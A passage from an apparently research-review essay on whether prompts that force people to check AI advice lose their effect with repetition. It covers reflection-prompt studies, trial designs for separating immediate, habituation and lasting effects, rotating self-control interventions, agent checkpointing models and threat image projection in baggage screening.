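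None of these studies measured the effect of a forcing step, though two included something like one. In one, people made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, as in the "update" design from the meal experiment. In the other, the housing website hid its suggestion until someone clicked for it, as in the "on demand" design. Neither study had a comparison group without the step.

The results suggest one way clinicians could learn to distrust a forcing step. As a clinician comes to trust the AI, she has less reason to think a prompt to check its suggestions is worth her time.

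### Prompts that ask for reflection

Two studies come closer to repeating a forcing step, because researchers asked students several times to write down their thoughts. In *ReflectEd*, Sakib, Tarin and colleagues (2025) had 20 students design posters in pairs over seven days. Between two meetings, software prompted each student to write short reflections. One group got a regular set of prompts. The other got a deeper set, which let students read a partner's earlier reflection on day 5 and added a planning exercise on day 6. The researchers rated the depth of each reflection from 1 to 4.

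| Day | What the prompt asked for | Regular group | Deeper group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the meeting and progress so far | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| 3 | What was hard or unexpected, with follow-up questions | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| 5 | A comparison with the day before and, in the deeper group, with the partner | 2.20 | 2.89 |

The students became more reflective over the sessions, but repetition may not be the cause, because the prompts also changed. A request for a summary tends to get a shallower answer than a request for an explanation. In the regular group, nearly all of the increase came when the question changed from "what happened" to "what was hard and why". In the deeper group, most of it came when the partner's reflection appeared. The final meeting was also approaching, and several students said they noticed the reminders more as it got closer.

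Students given the deeper prompts completed 80% of their reflections, compared with 97% in the regular group, and spent 228 seconds on each instead of 180. If the least interested students skipped day 5, the average for that day would rise without anyone thinking harder. With ten students in each group, a few absences could change that average. Sakib and colleagues present the figures as descriptive and do not claim that the prompts caused the differences.

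ReflectEd can't separate the effects of practice from those of novelty, because no student answered the same prompt on all three days. Separating them would require giving some students the day 5 prompt on day 1. The study also provides no evidence about overreliance, because the software gave no advice that a student could wrongly accept and students were not allowed to use language models for the poster.

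*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that combined reflection with AI advice in a four-week online programming course, where students could ask an AI for a hint when their code failed. In the first trial, one group got a reflection prompt before each hint, another got one afterwards, and a control group got only the hint. Reflecting before seeing the hint is a forcing step, although a weak one, because students could leave the answer blank, which is the easiest way to game the prompt.

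Students who saw the prompt first answered 13 of 16 planning prompts (81.3%), which asked for the steps needed to solve the problem. They answered 11 of 19 prompts (57.9%) that asked them to evaluate their approach and consider an alternative. These percentages are not very reliable because the counts are small and come from the same 12 students. Even if every answer had come from a different person, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

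The timing of the prompt made a clearer difference. Students answered 18 of the 48 prompts that came after a hint, significantly fewer than they answered before one (p = .003). Of those 18 answers, 11 mostly commented on whether the hint was good. Once students had the AI's help, few of them went back to think about the problem.

The forcing step showed no sign of improving students' work. Students solved the problem on their next attempt after 23.1% of hints in the group prompted beforehand and 22.0% of hints in the control group. Only 12 students in the prompted group and 8 in the control group completed at least one exchange, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

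In the second trial, each student saw the same prompt before every hint. One version asked what the bug might be, and the other also asked how it affected the program and how to fix it. Students who saw the longer version suggested more fixes (p = .002) but rated the hints as less helpful (p = .017). Success on the next attempt did not differ between the versions. The trade-off with satisfaction resembles the one in the meal experiment.

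The 64 students who used the system in the second trial received 411 hints, or about six each, so they repeated the same step a few times over several weeks. Comparing their answers could show whether a student's later reflections were emptier than her first. Choi and colleagues report totals for each version of the prompt but not changes over time, so this study doesn't separate the effects of practice and novelty either. A trend would also be hard to interpret, because students ask for hints when they are stuck, and the problems in week four may have been harder than those in week one.

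### When the prompt replaces self-checking

De Jong's position paper argues that repeated prompts could fail because people learn to answer them without engaging with the question. De Jong attributes this to habituation, but it is closer to gaming or learned click-through, since the person still responds. The paper cites evidence from security warnings, not AI advice.

A prompt could also keep working and still do harm, if people come to check the AI's output only when the software tells them to. The hospital would see good results for as long as the prompt appeared, and the harm would become visible only when a clinician moved to a ward with different software. De Jong therefore asks whether relying on reflective prompts could become a form of deskilling.

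Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The antibiotic trial offers weak evidence against it. A year after the justification prompt ended, clinicians who had used it were prescribing no more unnecessary antibiotics than the control group. If the prompt had replaced their own judgment, they should have been prescribing more. But they had seen the prompt too rarely for it to replace much of their judgment, and deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is simpler than reviewing many kinds of treatment.

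De Jong also points out that the effect depends on the user's knowledge. In the experiments with partial explanations, people engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. A junior doctor may therefore get little from a forcing step in her first month and more in her sixth, when she knows enough to answer the question. An expert may find the same step tedious from the start. If a hospital averaged their results, the junior doctor's growing benefit could hide the expert's fading benefit.

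### Whether forced thinking can become a habit

Repetition might also make checking a habit, the opposite of learned click-through. A clinician who has to name the patient's other drugs before every suggestion may, after some weeks, start opening the drug list before the prompt appears. The check would then take her less effort, and she might do it even when nobody asked.

The habit that forms will probably be narrow, because opening a drug list can become automatic but judging whether a diagnosis fits has to start afresh with each patient. A clinician who learns to check whenever the prompt appears may also stop checking once the prompt is removed. The habit has a better chance of surviving if she learns to check whenever the AI makes a suggestion.

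People who perform well during months of prompting may have formed a habit, or the prompting step may still be working as a reminder. Removing the step would help distinguish these explanations. The table below compares people who had the step with similar colleagues who used the same AI but never had it.

| Effect of repetition | Errors caught while the step is in place | Errors caught after its removal |
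|---|---|---|
| The effect fades | About as many as colleagues | About as many as colleagues |
| The step still works as a reminder | More | About as many as colleagues |
| The step replaces self-checking | More | Fewer |
| The step becomes a habit | More | More |

The existing evidence mostly fits the second row. For example, the justification prompt for antibiotics lost most of its advantage after it was removed. The lasting secure behaviour of Villamarín-Salomón's participants fits the fourth row better, but the rewards they received may have mattered more than the repetition.

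Studies of learning offer some indirect support. Choi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which students who had reflected on their work did better on later tests, two weeks later in one case. These results show that reflection can help people remember what they studied, but not that the students kept reflecting without being asked. Choi and colleagues also cite a study of AI hints. Once the hints stopped, students who had received them did worse on their first attempts than students who had never had any. A test for a habit of checking the AI's help therefore needs to remove the forcing step but keep the AI, because losing that help could mask the habit.

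A separate test without the AI would show whether the clinician's own judgment had changed. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that any claim about a change in human ability needs periodic measurements, using either short tasks without AI or standardized AI help. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) shows that a basic version is feasible. Its participants did eight sessions of puzzles and other mental tasks over four weeks, some with ChatGPT and some without. They took standard cognitive tests before and afterwards, and nobody dropped out. The study had no forcing step, but a third group could have used ChatGPT with one. Tests for the clinician would have to involve real treatment decisions, because a general cognitive test is unlikely to detect a habit of checking drug lists.

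Software logs could provide further evidence. If the clinician has formed a habit, she should open the drug list before accepting a suggestion on days when the prompt is switched off, both for suggestions that look odd and for those that turn out to be wrong. She also has to reject more of the wrong suggestions, because she could learn to open and close the list as automatically as she clicks "Confirm". According to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), repeated exposure can change how often people give way to an algorithm or the cases in which they do. A clinician with a useful habit might accept nearly as many suggestions as before, but fewer of the bad ones.

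De Jong cites research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players who used AI feedback over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use the feedback. Because people who choose to reflect may differ from those who don't, researchers would have to assign a forcing step at random. A hospital that compared its keenest users of the step with everyone else could find a large and lasting difference even if nobody had learned anything from it.

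Even a real habit of checking could miss some errors. A clinician who always checks for drug interactions will catch that kind of mistake, but she may then feel she has checked enough and accept a suggestion based on the wrong diagnosis. To test this, researchers would have to count errors not covered by the prompt as well as those that were.

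## A trial design that separates first effects from lasting effects

To find out whether a forcing step loses its effect, keeps working as a reminder or becomes a habit, a hospital has to compare clinicians who have used it for different lengths of time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi of Stanford University propose a trial design for this comparison. Their design is for testing AI advice, but it needs only one change to test forcing steps.

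They also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance from papers dated January 2023 to June 2026, all of which gave at least some people the algorithm more than once. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lasted after the algorithm was removed. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, fewer than the clinician with 40 prompts makes in a day.

The figure of 51 is approximate. An AI tool searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and one researcher then checked the extracted data. She corrected the tool's answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials, including 22 that dealt with it but that the tool had missed. But the share is so low that a few more mistakes would hardly change the conclusion.

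### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each comparing outcomes at the same decision between different histories of use. They vary the AI's advice, but to study a forcing step, the hospital should give everyone the advice throughout and vary only the step.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. They show how often people accept wrong advice at their 200th decision, which the clinician reaches at the end of her first working week.

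| First 199 decisions | Decision 200 | Symbol | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the step | Without the step | Y(0,0) | 50% |
| Without the step | With the step | Y(0,1) | 30% |
| With the step | With the step | Y(1,1) | 45% |
| With the step | Without the step | Y(1,0) | 48% |

The four effects are differences between these averages.

| Effect | What it compares | Calculation | Percentage points |
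|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, δ | A first use of the step with never having it | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Habituation effect, Δ | Constant use with a first use | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 45 − 30 = +15 |
| Global effect, τ | Constant use with never having it | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Skilling effect, λ | Losing the step after constant use with never having it | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 48 − 50 = −2 |

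Adding the first two rows gives the third, because Y(0,1) cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = τ

Here −20 + 15 = −5. The outcome in this example is a mistake, so a negative number means an improvement. In the paper, a higher outcome is better, so the signs have the opposite meaning.

A trial that measured only τ would find that the step prevents 5 mistakes per 100 wrong suggestions, but not whether that effect had changed with use. If the step was strong at first and has lost three quarters of its effect, the hospital might redesign it. If its effect was this weak from the start (δ = −5, Δ = 0), the hospital might replace it. If it confused people at first and helped once they had learned to use it (δ = +5, Δ = −10), the hospital might offer training before people start using it.

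The skilling effect, λ, measures what remains of the step's effect after the step is removed. In the example, λ is slightly negative, so people may have kept a little of the habit of checking. A positive λ would suggest that the step had replaced their own checking. However, λ describes only the first decision after removal, and a habit that survives that decision could still disappear within a month.

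### A wider meaning of habituation

The name "habituation effect" is misleading to readers who know the psychological term, because Δ covers every change that comes from repeated exposure, including improvement with practice. A clinician who has learned to paste the same reason into a box adds to Δ, even if she still responds to seeing the box as strongly as before.

The wide meaning of "habituation" comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), the paper on which Wang and Baiocchi based their design. There the word covers habituation "or some other general form of learning". In one of the paper's examples, a study mailed American households a monthly report on their energy use. The first report reduced consumption, but the effect shrank dramatically after a few more. Households might have stopped opening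 the envelopes, or they might have read every report and run out of easy savings. Basse and colleagues split the total effect into the same two parts, but they write the habituation effect as λ, the letter Wang and Baiocchi use for the skilling effect.

### Changes that repetition did not cause

The immediate effect can itself change during a trial. At the first decision nobody has a history, so Δ is zero and τ equals δ. The change in the global effect between the first decision and decision t is therefore

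τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

Suppose the step lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 25 points at the first decision. By decision 200, its effect among people who have used it throughout has shrunk to 5 points, a loss of 20. Among people who first use it at decision 200, it still lowers acceptance by 20 points, so repetition accounts for 15 of the lost points. The other 5 come from something else that changed, such as the mix of patients or the clinicians' experience. A hospital that compared only the beginning and the end might attribute the whole loss to repetition.

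Growing trust in the AI and carry-over from other dialogs can also weaken the immediate effect, because both can make people pay less attention even to a step they have never seen. Neither would show up in Δ if it affected both groups equally, and redesigning the step more often might not solve it.

### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to groups. One group always has the step and another never does. Some groups start without it, get it at different points, and then keep it. The rest start with it and lose it at different points. An ordinary stepped wedge trial has only the groups that start without the step and get it later.

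Each person serves as a comparison for others until she switches. For the first 199 decisions, someone due to start the step at decision 200 counts as a person who never had it. Her result at decision 200 helps estimate δ and Δ. Someone who loses the step at decision 200 provides the estimate of λ in the same way.

Wang and Baiocchi also derive how large the groups should be. Their formula minimizes the worst-case total squared error of the four estimates, under an assumption about which outcomes are possible. For a trial with five decisions per person, it puts about 15% of people in the group that never has the treatment and 12% in the group that always has it. Each of the four starting groups gets 10% to 12%, and each of the four stopping groups gets 7% to 9%. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four estimates depend on it.

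Testing every possible switch point would take too many groups in a long trial. With 200 decisions, there would be 199 starting points and 199 stopping points, which makes 400 groups when the two that never switch are included. A hospital interested only in decision 200 could use four groups, one for each row of the first table. If it also wanted to see how the effect developed, it could add four groups that start or stop at decision 50 or 100, for a total of eight.

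The four formulas don't use a person's results after her switch, though those results would help in studying fading. By decision 200, a clinician who started the step at decision 101 has had it 100 times, and one who started at decision 151 has had it 50 times. Comparing them with people who had it from the start would show whether most of the loss came in the first 50 uses. Results from people who had lost the step earlier would show how long any habit lasted.

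### Why a coin toss at each decision gives the wrong answer

It would be simpler to switch the step on or off at random for each decision. In the review, 52 of the 274 trials randomized individual decisions this way. The method works if having the step on one decision doesn't affect later ones. If it does, the trial compares decisions made with and without the step by people who have had it about half the time. The hospital needs to compare what happens when everyone has the step every time with what happens when nobody ever has it, and neither condition in the trial matches those.

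In the example, suppose that using the step for half of the earlier decisions produces half the change that constant use does. People then accept 37.5% of wrong advice when the step is on (halfway between 30% and 45%) and 49% when it is off (halfway between 50% and 48%). The trial would measure a reduction of 11.5 points, more than twice the 5 points the hospital would get from permanent use.

The size of this error depends on how the effect fades. If only the number of exposures matters and the loss levels off after 50 exposures, people who have had the step 100 times will respond much like people who have had it 200 times, so the error at decision 200 will be small. If the loss depends on how often the step appears, a longer trial will not remove the error.

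The error can go in either direction, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) showed for courts. It discusses a trial in Wisconsin in which a single judge saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that appears only half the time but use one that always appears. The trial would then underestimate the effect of introducing the score for everyone.

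Raji and Liu calculate the trial's error under a simple model in which exposure makes judges more willing to follow the score. If half the cases have a score, the trial underestimates the effect by aρ/2, where a is how much the chance of following the score rises between no exposure and full exposure, and ρ is the average difference between the decision the score recommends and the one the judge would make alone. With a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the error is 4 percentage points. In a second model, judges become less willing to follow the score as they see more high-risk ratings, and the trial overestimates the effect.

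The team that ran the Wisconsin trial looked for signs that one case influenced the next and found none. Raji and Liu point out that the test reordered the cases but kept the share of cases with a score the same. It therefore could not detect a reaction to that share.

### The alert-fatigue case

Wang and Baiocchi work out the error for three models of changing behaviour. In the first, people increasingly agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. In the second, they learn when to trust it. In the third, which Wang and Baiocchi call alert fatigue, people agree with the AI less after seeing it make mistakes. This is learned distrust, and again the AI's advice varies, not a forcing step.

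In the alert-fatigue model, seeing the advice raises the chance that a person agrees with it by

β_Z + β_S·S

where β_Z is the rise at first exposure and S is a running average of the mistakes she has recently seen. Because β_S is negative, each mistake lowers her agreement for a while. If the AI is right in a share μ of cases, S settles at an average of 1 − μ when she always sees the advice. When she sees it with probability p, S settles at only p(1 − μ), because she misses some of the mistakes.

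Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so each percentage point of extra agreement adds 2μ − 1 points of correct decisions. In a long trial, the true global effect and the estimate from randomizing each decision are

true effect = (2μ − 1)[β_Z + β_S(1 − μ)]

estimate = (2μ − 1)[β_Z + p·β_S(1 − μ)]

For example, suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, β_Z = 0.30, β_S = −0.20 and p = 0.5. At first, the advice raises the share of correct decisions by 15 percentage points. With constant use the benefit falls to 12.5 points, but the trial's estimate is 13.75. The estimate includes only half of the loss because people in the trial saw only half of the AI's mistakes.

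An error of 1.25 points is small, and it is the largest the model gives for this β_S and p when the AI is right more than half the time, because the error peaks at an accuracy of 75%. The forcing example has a much larger error because its effect fades far more. The model assumes that people find out whether the AI was right before their next decision, but clinicians often do not.

### The cost in people

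It can be worth accepting a small error from randomizing each decision, because the double wedge needs many more participants. In the simulations of alert fatigue, the double wedge's estimate of the average global effect was usually less accurate than the estimate from randomizing each decision. It was more accurate only with more than about 5,800 people and a β_S of −0.20, the strongest fading that Wang and Baiocchi simulated. In the model of growing agreement with the AI, the double wedge needed about 175 people to be more accurate at the strongest setting and about 3,700 at the weakest. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

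A hospital that needs to estimate only τ would do better to assign each clinician to have the step always or never. Everyone then contributes to that estimate at every decision, whereas in the double wedge with five decisions, only 27% of people still contribute at the fifth. But this simpler trial cannot estimate δ, Δ or λ, and a trial that randomizes each decision can estimate them only with strong assumptions about how people change.

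In the forcing example, the required sample size grows quickly. The table gives the number of people needed in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, if each person reviews one wrong suggestion at decision 200.

| Effect | Size in the example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, δ | 20 points | About 90 |
| Habituation, Δ | 15 points | About 160 |
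| Global, τ | 5 points | About 1,560 |
| Skilling, λ | 2 points | About 9,800 |

A single hospital might be able to measure the loss from repetition, but it is unlikely to detect a 2-point effect from habit. If the AI is wrong in only one case in ten and the 200th case is chosen at random, only a tenth of the people will provide useful data, so the hospital will need ten times as many people. It could combine several decisions after the switch, but after the first decision, the people in the starting group would no longer be using the step for the first time.

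The design also assumes that one clinician's exposure does not affect another's decisions, but clinicians talk to each other. A colleague who has had the step for months can show a newcomer the quickest way past it. The newcomer's first response would then be weaker, making both δ and the loss from repetition look smaller than they are. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or groups of clinicians together in such cases, which requires an even larger trial. Clinicians should also not know when their step will start or stop, because the design assumes that future changes do not affect present decisions.

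### What the habituation effect leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of Δ would not identify which of the five causes of fading produced the 15-point loss. The design removes the effect of general fatigue because clinicians in every group work the same long shifts. But if the step itself is tiring, that fatigue still contributes to Δ, along with habituation, learned click-through, learned distrust of the step and gaming. Δ could also be near zero because people got better at answering the question, which offset the effect of paying it less attention.

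Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to learn why people's behaviour changed. Interviews could reveal distrust, and perhaps gaming if the clinicians trust the interviewer. They are less suited to detecting habituation, which people may not notice in themselves.

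## Rotated prompts, rest periods and planted errors

A hospital that has measured a 15-point loss from repetition could vary what the prompt asks for, show the prompt less often, or plant errors so that staff keep finding some. Researchers have tested varied and less frequent prompts on people trying to spend less time online, and airports use planted errors to keep baggage screeners alert. There is much less evidence from people checking AI advice.

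### Rotating what the user has to do

HabitLab, a browser extension from Stanford University, changes the intervention itself, whereas polymorphic warnings change only in appearance. Users choose the websites they want to spend less time on, and HabitLab makes those sites less convenient. It may hide the news feed on one visit to Facebook, and on the next it may ask the user to set a time limit, or it may close the tab after a minute unless she asks for more time.

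In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) compared a fixed intervention with one picked at random on each visit. Their 217 new users alternated between the two in randomly ordered blocks of one to seven days. With the fixed intervention, daily time on a site rose by about 25% for each day the user had already seen that intervention. This estimate comes from only 124 daily records, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 51%. Part of the rise may also be a general return to old habits, unrelated to the particular intervention.

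Users spent an estimated 96 seconds a day on a site when the interventions rotated, 34% less than the 146 seconds with a fixed intervention. The paper reports p < .01 for this difference, but its test statistic (χ² = 4.88 with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about .03.

Rotation also led more people to quit. After seven days, 39% of users who had started with rotation still had HabitLab running, compared with 68% of those who had started with a fixed intervention. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that these departures could explain some of the time saved, because the people who quit may have been those the interventions did not help. A second study, which lasted ten weeks and covered only the 91 people who had kept the default settings, again found that more people quit when HabitLab rotated through all its default interventions than when it used one.

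Whether rotation saved more time overall than a fixed intervention depends on how long the users who quit then spent on the site. If they went back to B seconds a day, the average saving per original user on day seven would be 0.68 × (B − 146) with a fixed intervention and 0.39 × (B − 96) with rotation. Rotation saves more time only if B is less than about 213 seconds. The experiment had no days without an intervention, so it did not measure B.

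A short explanation seemed to prevent much of the quitting. In a third study, all 93 users had rotating interventions, and some also saw a message whenever a new one appeared. The message named the intervention and reminded them that HabitLab might show a different one on each visit. After a week, 79% of the users who saw the message remained, compared with 44% of those who didn't. The groups were small and the result was barely significant (p of about .04), but such a message takes almost no effort to add.

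A clinician usually can't uninstall a forcing step, so her annoyance would show up as complaints and shortcuts. Rotating the prompts should work against habituation and learned click-through, because the prompt and the movement it requires keep changing. It should also slow gaming until she has found a shortcut for each step, but it does nothing about learned distrust.

The hospital also needs several steps that work. If it rotates one effective step with two that do nothing, it gets a third of the benefit on average. Even if rotation stopped the fading completely, it would be better than using the effective step alone only if that step would otherwise have lost more than two thirds of its effect. The need for several effective steps is a serious obstacle, because researchers running single-session tests have struggled to find even one forcing question that reliably reduces overreliance.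 No published trial seems to have rotated forcing steps on AI advice.

### Letting users choose the difficulty

HabitLab later added a prompt that let people choose no intervention or an easy, medium or hard one when they visited a chosen site. The harder interventions worked better. The median Facebook session lasted 199 seconds without an intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

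*Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) followed the 1,240 people who answered this prompt at least 200 times. Most started by choosing an intervention, but by the 200th choice, 73% chose none. People who found the interventions irritating and kept them on may have uninstalled HabitLab before reaching 200 choices, so this group probably overrepresents those who turned them off. Even so, these volunteers had installed the program to restrain themselves.

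Few users had openly given up on their goals. Another version of the prompt let 644 people choose when to be asked again, and the most common combination of answers was no intervention now and another question on the next visit. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this let people put off their goal without feeling that they had abandoned it. People took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer the prompt, and it made no detectable difference to how long they stayed on the site.

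Users of another self-control app behaved similarly. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* reports that 252 of the app's 472 daily users (53%) received no nudges, because they had turned them off or set the limit too high to trigger them. A hospital that let clinicians skip the forcing step case by case should expect most of them to skip it most of the time, including those who had asked for it.

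### A pause that kept working

The best evidence for repeating the same step comes from an app called one sec. When a user opens an app that she wants to use less, one sec shows her a message, makes her wait briefly and lets her cancel. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. Users cancelled 36% of their attempts to open the apps. By the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week, and openings had fallen by 57%.

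These figures suggest that the pause lost little of its effect. If the 57% is relative to all attempts in the first week, there were 43 openings for every 63 attempts in the sixth week, so users were still cancelling about 32% of attempts. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, Grüning's dissertation, extends the work to 1,039 users followed for 13 weeks on average.

These results call for caution, partly because people tend to install such an app when their phone use is at its worst, so some of the fall in attempts might have happened anyway. Grüning also belongs to the app's team, according to one sec's website. Other nudges have faded much faster. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used milder features built into iPhones, people began to return to their old pattern after a few days.

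The users of one sec had chosen the friction, which probably helped because they agreed with its purpose and had less reason to look for a way around it than a clinician whose hospital imposes a step on her. But choice can't be the whole explanation, because HabitLab's users had chosen their friction too. HabitLab users were prompted to renew that decision at the moment of temptation, with "no intervention" one click away. The pause in one sec came automatically, and the easy way out of it was to do what the user had wanted when choosing the friction.

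The pause also doesn't depend much on attention, because it lasts just as long the thousandth time, whether or not the user reads the message. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, Grüning and colleagues found that the option to cancel had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but the message asking people to deliberate did not. The app therefore seems to work as friction, making a careless action slightly less convenient.

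A short wait is enough when the goal is to do less of something, but a clinician still has to judge the suggestion after waiting a few seconds. Nobody seems to have tested the "wait" design from the meal experiment over weeks of repeated use.

### Fewer prompts and time to recover

If attention falls with each showing and recovers with time, a prompt that appears less often should get more attention each time. The following example is invented. Suppose a new prompt has a 100% chance of making the clinician think. Each showing lowers the current chance by 2% of its value, and each night restores half of the distance back to 100%. After a while the days settle into a pattern in which the loss by day equals the recovery by night. If she sees n prompts a day, her chance s at the start of the day then satisfies

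s = 0.5 + 0.5 × s × 0.98ⁿ

| Prompts a day | Chance of thinking, first prompt | Chance of thinking, daily average | Prompts she thinks about each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64% | 45% | 17.8 |
| 10 | 85% | 77% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 93% | 90% | 3.6 |

Cutting the prompts from 40 to 10 raises her average attention from 45% to 77%, but she thinks about fewer than half as many suggestions. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4 of 40 cases, and she catches an error whenever she thinks about the suggestion but never without a prompt. She then catches an average of 1.8 errors a day with 40 prompts. If 10 prompts are placed at random, only one on average accompanies an error, so she catches 0.8.

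Spaced prompts therefore need to be targeted at doubtful suggestions. To match the result of showing all 40 prompts, 10 prompts must cover at least 2.3 of the 4 errors, so at least 23% of them must accompany a wrong suggestion. With 4 prompts, at least half must. If the hospital cannot tell which suggestions are doubtful, spacing the prompts out saves her time and preserves her attention but lets more errors through.

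The example favors spacing by assuming that a night's rest helps as much in the tenth week as in the first. It also covers only habituation, not learned distrust.

HabitLab provides a rare randomized test of how often to prompt users, though it measured quitting rather than attention. Kovacs and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the difficulty prompt on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or none. People prompted on a quarter of visits were 22% less likely to quit at any given time than people prompted on every visit (95% interval 8% to 34%). Quitting did not differ significantly between people who were never prompted and people who were always prompted. Kovacs and colleagues think an occasional prompt reminds people the program is there and gives them a sense of control.

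### When an AI agent should ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a decision-theoretic model of how often an AI agent should ask for confirmation during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, edited images and played a video game. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

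The model looks for the checkpoints that make this process as short as possible. It assumes that once the agent makes a mistake, everything after it is wrong too. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the agent will next ask her after step j. With equal times for every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ πₘ·[d(m − i) + f + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

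c is the time for one confirmation, and P is the chance that every step since i is right. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake might have happened, with probability πₘ. In that case, the user inspects m − i steps at d seconds each and explains the correction in f seconds. The agent then redoes the steps from m to j at r seconds each, and the task continues from the last good step. A computer can solve this backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

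In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used to test the model, the agent took eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so it got the whole task right 34% of the time (0.875⁸). Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the first step was wrong and the user checked only at the end, the agent had to redo all eight steps, which took 160 seconds. A check after step four would have cut that to 80 seconds, but it would only have added time if the mistake was in step eight.

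In the test, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with either the model's checkpoints or a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them. As expected, the benefit depended on when the mistake came. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when it came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% to it when the mistake came late.

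This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can be better than one at the end, but it provides little evidence about fading. The study compared several checks with a single check, not with a prompt at every step, and a session lasted about 15 minutes. Six of the seven tasks each person did contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully.

The model also assumes that people's checks are always right, however many they have done. In the first study, people failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. Missing an error is particularly damaging under this model because the system then treats every step up to that checkpoint as verified, so if something looks wrong later, the user starts searching after the real mistake.

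Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's estimated accuracy as it works, which would make checks rarer as successes accumulate. If the software counts every approved step as a success, the estimate will rise even when users approve steps without reading them. Suppose it starts at 90%, weighted as if it came from ten earlier steps. After 40 approvals that nobody read, the estimate would be (9 + 40)/(10 + 40), or 98%, and the agent would ask less often. The estimate needs a source independent of user approvals, such as data on how agents perform in real use, which Zhou and colleagues also suggest.

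A version of the model for repeated use would drop the assumption that checks are perfect. Instead, the chance of catching an error would fall with recent prompts and recover during breaks, as in the invented example. Each extra checkpoint would then make the later ones less reliable. Fitting such a model would require data on how quickly people's checking declines and recovers, which studies of AI advice have not yet provided.

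### Breaks and changes of task

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose resting the person as well as the prompt. An employer could enforce breaks, split the supervision of long tasks into shifts, or move people between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. The paper does not test these measures.

Breaks would help mainly with fatigue and habituation. The experiment that spread occupation predictions over ten short sessions is a reason not to expect too much from breaks alone.

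A clinician who moves to another task gets a rest from the prompt while she keeps working, as long as the new task doesn't have similar prompts. An afternoon of reviewing cases without the AI might help in a way that a break cannot, because she would practise the judgments that the forcing step requires. A hospital could test this by assigning some clinicians to unassisted afternoons and others to ordinary ones, then comparing how many wrong suggestions each group caught the next morning.

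### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security officers have the clinician's problem in an extreme form, because they look at X-ray images of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags, so that officers find a threat from time to time. After an officer decides, the system identifies any projected item, so she learns at once if she missed it.

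Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use threat image projection to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats. Many countries require it by law. It addresses learned distrust, or something close to it, because it gives officers a reason to think the next bag might matter. It does not reduce the number of images officers see, so any habituation to ordinary bags would continue.

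Flaws in projected images can reveal that they aren't real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of these images. The screeners found visual artifacts in 24% of them, and some images showed scenarios that would never occur in a real bag. The researchers warn that such flaws could make the method less effective. An officer who has learned to look for an edge around a projected gun would score well but might still miss a real gun. The study didn't measure detection, so it doesn't show how often officers use such clues.

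It is also hard to prove that projection helps officers find real threats, because real bombs are so rare. The same rarity is why airports need projection. An airport can measure how many projected items its staff detect, or send people through with dummy weapons, but both methods test staff only on planted items.

### Planted errors in AI output

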